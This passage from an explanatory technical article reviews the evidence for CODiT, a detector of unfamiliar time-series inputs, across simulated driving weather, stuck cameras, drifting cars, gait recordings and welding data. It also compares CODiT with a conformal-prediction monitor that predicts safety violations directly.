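CODiT could also keep Fisher's formula but treat the Fisher value as a score to be ranked. Developers would set aside additional normal traces, compute the Fisher value of one random window from each, and rank the new window's value among them. The ranking argument would then apply to the final score, however the n tests depend on one another. At ε = 0.05 this would take at least 20 additional traces, and the bound would still hold only on average over calibration data.

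## How well does CODiT detect shifts, and what does an alarm say about safety?

In the 2022 preprint, CODiT separated OOD windows from normal ones better than competing detectors in most of the driving and gait experiments. This evidence is limited because the bad weather was artificial and the gait results depend on five healthy test subjects. An alarm means only that a window is unfamiliar, and a system can often handle unfamiliar inputs safely.

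### Simulated weather

Kaur and colleagues recorded 60 drives in clear daytime weather in the CARLA simulator. They used 20 for training, 13 for calibration and 27 for testing. To create OOD data, they ran the 27 test drives through Automold, which adds weather effects to road images. The rain, fog, snow or darkness starts at nothing and builds up during the drive. Each OOD drive shows the same roads as a normal one, so differences in scenery can't explain the results.

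Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC, then the share of OOD windows detected, both in percent. The VAE detector is from Cai and Koutsoukos, the β-VAE detector is from Ramakrishna and colleagues, and the optical-flow detector is from Feng and colleagues.

| Shift | VAE | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 53.56 / 0 | 92.07 / 81.00 | 84.21 / 27.63 | **99.71 / 98.57** |
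| Fog | 52.02 / 2.30 | 41.02 / 2.75 | 86.09 / 28.01 | **99.66 / 98.05** |
| Snow | 53.23 / 0 | **97.52 / 99.69** | 95.91 / 78.20 | 96.67 / 86.47 |
| Night | 50.86 / 1.78 | 95.57 / 71.90 | 75.07 / 0.40 | **98.94 / 94.55** |

CODiT was the best detector on rain, fog and night. On snow, the β-VAE detector was ahead by less than a point in AUROC but detected 13 percentage points more of the OOD windows.

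CODiT's detection rate depends on the percentage of normal windows that the threshold is set to accept. Kaur and colleagues give this percentage as 95% in the text but 90% in the table's header. If the header is right, the reported detection rates come with false alarms on 10% of normal windows, and the detection rates could be lower if false alarms were limited to 5%.

Neither measure uses CODiT's own alarm threshold, ε. AUROC needs no threshold, and the detection rate uses a threshold set to give the chosen pass rate on normal data. The table therefore shows how well the Fisher value ranks windows, but not how many OOD windows CODiT would catch at ε = 0.05 with only 13 calibration traces.

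CODiT also detected shifts quickly. After the first OOD window, its average delay was zero in fog and snow, 0.15 windows in rain and 1.41 windows at night. The optical-flow detector's average delay at night was 85.4 windows.

Such quick detection is a little surprising when the weather builds up gradually. CODiT may have reacted to flicker introduced by the editing software. If the software edits each frame separately, rain streaks or patches of fog may jump about between frames, and a network trained to judge the order of frames could be sensitive to that. A test on footage of real bad weather would show whether this explanation is right.

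The VAE detector's near-random scores also need caution. Yang and colleagues, who include two of CODiT's other authors, tested the same detector on simulated drives with a car ahead and light rain in the training data. Its AUROC was 99.02% in snow, 96.42% at night and 95.54% in fog, compared with 52.02% for fog in CODiT's experiment. The two experiments used different data, so neither result is necessarily wrong, but a baseline that varies this much is a poor guide to how far ahead CODiT would be on other data.

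Yang and colleagues' own detector compares each frame with 141 stored training images. Its AUROC was 97.22% in heavy rain, 99.70% in fog, 100% in snow and 97.50% at night. Their tables for simulated driving do not include CODiT, so there is no direct comparison. The high scores show that a detector can recognize simulated weather without using the order of the frames.

### Stuck cameras and drifting cars

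The replay and drift experiments are closer to CODiT's purpose, because they involve temporal OOD windows. The replay data, which imitate a stuck camera, came from the same 27 clear test drives as the weather data. For drift, Kaur and colleagues split 72 real recordings of cars driving straight into 24 for training, 14 for calibration and 34 for testing, and used 100 recordings of drifting cars as OOD data.

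The paper presents its main results as graphs. CODiT beat the optical-flow detector on both datasets, in AUROC and in the share of OOD windows caught with 95% of normal windows passing. On drift, with five tests per window, it reached an AUROC of 90.78%, which means it ranked about one in eleven random pairs of drift and normal windows in the wrong order.

The drift result does not show that CODiT recognizes drifting in particular, because every normal recording shows a car driving straight. A detector that responded to any sideways movement would also do well on this test, but it would raise false alarms on ordinary bends. Ruling this out would require normal data that includes ordinary cornering. The normal and drift clips are also separate recordings, so differences in location or filming may have made them easier to tell apart.

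The replay test is weak for a different reason, because a few lines of code that check whether consecutive images are identical would catch the simulated fault. CODiT has the advantage of detecting this fault without a rule written for it, and it can detect other faults too.

Kaur and colleagues also trained networks for windows of 18 and 20 frames instead of 16, and CODiT again did better than the optical-flow detector on the drift data. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on using exactly 16 frames, but 20 frames is only 25% longer. A slower shift, such as a car gradually wandering out of its lane, might need a much longer window.

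### Gait recordings

The gait experiment used a public dataset of walking patterns, which Kaur and colleagues describe as measurements from force-sensitive resistors attached to the body. Of the 16 healthy people in the dataset, six supplied the training data, five the calibration data and five the normal test data. The OOD data were 27 records from severely affected patients, nine each for ALS, Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease.

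The optical-flow detector can't process these data, so Kaur and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine as their own baseline. It draws a boundary around normal examples and treats anything outside it as anomalous. Its inputs were measures of how strongly each window's values were correlated over time. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the baseline first and CODiT second.

| OOD group | 16 datapoints | 18 datapoints | 20 datapoints |
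|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | **78.25** / 68.62 | 77.73 / **79.61** | 77.99 / **80.69** |
| Parkinson's | 74.11 / **85.38** | 74.18 / **84.25** | 74.52 / **84.40** |
| Huntington's | 76.97 / **94.17** | 76.64 / **95.42** | 76.68 / **93.74** |
| All patients | 76.23 / **83.85** | 75.99 / **86.66** | 76.21 / **86.68** |

CODiT beat the baseline in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with its largest lead on Huntington's disease. In the other, ALS at the shortest window length, it trailed by almost 10 points.

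CODiT's ALS score rose by 11 points when each window had two more datapoints, but its Parkinson's score fell by about one and the baseline's scores barely changed. Two datapoints seem unlikely to add that much information about ALS. Chance differences between trained networks are a plausible cause, and repeated training runs would show how large those differences are. Without such runs, CODiT's lead of two or three points on ALS at the longer lengths is weak evidence that it outperforms the baseline.

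The number of people matters more here than the number of windows, because windows from one person resemble each other. For each disease, the test compares nine patients with five healthy people, or 45 pairs. One healthy person with an unusual walk could lower CODiT's scores for all three diseases. A baseline from a separate research group would also be more convincing than one built for the CODiT paper.

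None of this is evidence that CODiT can diagnose disease. It can flag a walk as different from those of a few healthy people, but it can't identify the cause. An injured knee, old age or a badly fitted sensor might trigger the same alarm. A diagnostic study would need patients with mild symptoms and people with other conditions that affect walking, matched for age and walking speed.

The 2024 journal article returns to driving and gait, so it doesn't extend the evidence to a new application.

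### An independent test on welding data

Researchers at the University of Wuppertal tested CODiT on arc-welding data in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*. They had trained models to predict from current and voltage whether a weld was satisfactory. The training and validation data contained about 53,000 welding cycles from overlap joints, where one metal sheet lies on another. The test data contained about 105,000 cycles from T-joints, where the sheets meet at a right angle.

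CODiT scored 0.22 on their measure, with a standard deviation of 0.06 over five training runs. The best method scored 0.35 ± 0.08. It used a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, and treated a cycle as OOD if the network assigned a low probability to its sequence of signals. A simple detector based on the confidence of an ordinary neural network scored 0.28.

This looks like a clear defeat, but the measure is not AUROC and is hard to interpret. It is

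score = (1.5 × ID − OOD) / (1.5 × ID),

where ID and OOD are a model's success at predicting weld quality on in-distribution and OOD data, here measured by the F1 score. The idea is that a good detector should separate data on which the model does well from data on which it does badly. If the model does equally well on both, the score is 1/3. By this calculation, which is original to this reference, a score of 0.22 corresponds to predictions about 17% better on the OOD data. Even the winning 0.35 corresponds to predictions only 2 or 3% worse.

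The score also depends on how good both the detector and the weld predictor are. CODiT doesn't predict weld quality, but its row in the results has an F1 score of 0.44 for weld quality, compared with 0.65 for the transformer. The paper mistakenly describes CODiT as reconstruction-based, which adds some doubt about which score the researchers computed. Their result doesn't support using CODiT on welding data, but it also leaves open how well CODiT can tell the two kinds of joint apart.

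### From an alarm to a danger

Even when a detector is accurate, most of its alarms can be false if OOD windows are rare. Suppose that it catches 98% of OOD windows and flags 5% of normal ones, which is roughly CODiT's result in simulated fog if the pass rate was 95%. If one window in ten is OOD, about 69% of alarms are correct. If one in 1,000 is OOD, only about 2% are correct. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the preprint.)

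A correct alarm still doesn't mean an accident is coming. Yang and colleagues tested their detector on 105 simulated drives in which an attacker had painted misleading lines on the road. The detector flagged all 105, but the car crashed in only 64 and made the turn safely in the other 41.

The alarms had some value as warnings, coming about 60 frames before the crash on average. When Yang and colleagues made the detector less sensitive, it missed some of the OOD drives but still flagged every drive that ended in a crash. They suggest that the crash drives deviated further from the training data. In this experiment, then, the degree of unfamiliarity was some indication of danger.

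Lin and colleagues argue that OOD detection and safety monitoring are separate tasks, because a network may generalize to unfamiliar inputs and the whole system may stay safe even when the network makes mistakes. Their group includes six of CODiT's eight authors, among them Kaur and Lee, and they cite CODiT as an example of the approach they criticize.

They illustrate it with cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed the gravity, the pole's length and the pole's mass. A run counted as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. For each setting, they averaged 100 simulations and estimated how likely the resulting movements were under the training distribution.

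The likelihood was high only at the training settings. At many other settings it dropped sharply even though the cart and pole stayed well within their limits. The controller handled changes in the pole's mass on average, but it did worse as gravity increased and for a certain range of pole lengths. An alarm based on likelihood would have gone off in both harmless and harmful cases.

The experiment shows that unfamiliar situations and unsafe ones aren't always the same, which is enough to support the argument. It doesn't show how often they differ for a car. Cartpole uses four measurements instead of a camera image, and a run of 20 steps leaves little time for small errors to build up into a failure.

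### Predicting safety violations directly

Lin and colleagues propose a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to break a stated safety rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. At each time step it does the following:

1. A neural network predicts the next five states of the system from the last five.
2. The monitor computes the smallest margin by which the predicted states satisfy the rule. A negative margin means a violation.
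3. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance C for prediction error.

The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a method that does not require new data to resemble the calibration data. C is the (1 − δₜ) quantile of the prediction errors so far, and the monitor updates δₜ by

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. If large errors become frequent, δₜ falls and the allowance grows. Lin and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so that in the long run the allowance is large enough 90% of the time.

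The guarantee is weaker over short runs. After T steps, the share of steps with a sufficient allowance is at least 1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ) on average. With their value of γ = 0.005, this is 0.9 − 21/T, or 79.5% after 200 steps (an original calculation). The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so failures can cluster at the most dangerous moments. Lin and colleagues found that the share of runs satisfying the safety rule dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

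A larger allowance means more false alarms. To reduce them, the monitor saves cases in which its predictions were badly wrong and trains additional predictors on those cases, a process called incremental learning. It then chooses the predictor that best matches the current situation.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small car drove around a square of hallways, using 21 lidar rays to measure its distance to the walls. In the other, a race car shared a track with other vehicles. The table shows the most severe shift of each kind: five missing lidar rays, and up to five other vehicles instead of the one in training. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The monitor can warn of a violation at most five steps ahead.

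| Shift | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing lidar rays | Prediction only | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| | With allowance and incremental learning | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| More vehicles | Prediction only | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.16 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
| | With allowance and incremental learning | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |

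The full monitor predicted almost all violations, but about a quarter of its alarms were false in the first case and two fifths in the second. With missing lidar rays, most of the improvement came from incremental learning, which needs examples of the new condition. The monitor therefore reached a recall of 0.94 only after learning from this fault, and 0.56 is probably a better estimate of its recall the first time a car loses five rays.

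The small car also hit walls in some runs under normal conditions, and only 40% of those violations were predicted without an allowance. An OOD detector does not help predict them, because the inputs resemble the training data and the detector is designed not to raise an alarm on such data.

### Where OOD alarms remain useful

Lin and colleagues assume that their monitor receives the system's state, the map and the positions of all obstacles without error. A stuck camera or heavy fog can make that assumption false. If a car locates obstacles from a frozen image, the monitor may predict a safe path even though the obstacles have moved. CODiT covers different failures from the monitor because it examines the sensor data themselves. A car could respond to its alarm by disregarding the monitor's prediction and using another sensor or slowing down.

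OOD alarms can also help developers decide when a model needs new training data. The Wuppertal researchers simulated a production line with 53 successive batches of welds and retrained their quality model only when their transformer-based detector raised an alarm. They retrained it for 17 batches and needed 67.9% fewer labelled welds, a substantial saving because each label requires cutting a weld open. The model did worse for a while after the first shifts, but from about the twentieth batch it did roughly as well as one retrained on every batch. A false alarm here leads to some unnecessary inspections, whereas one that makes a car brake hard on a motorway could cause a collision.
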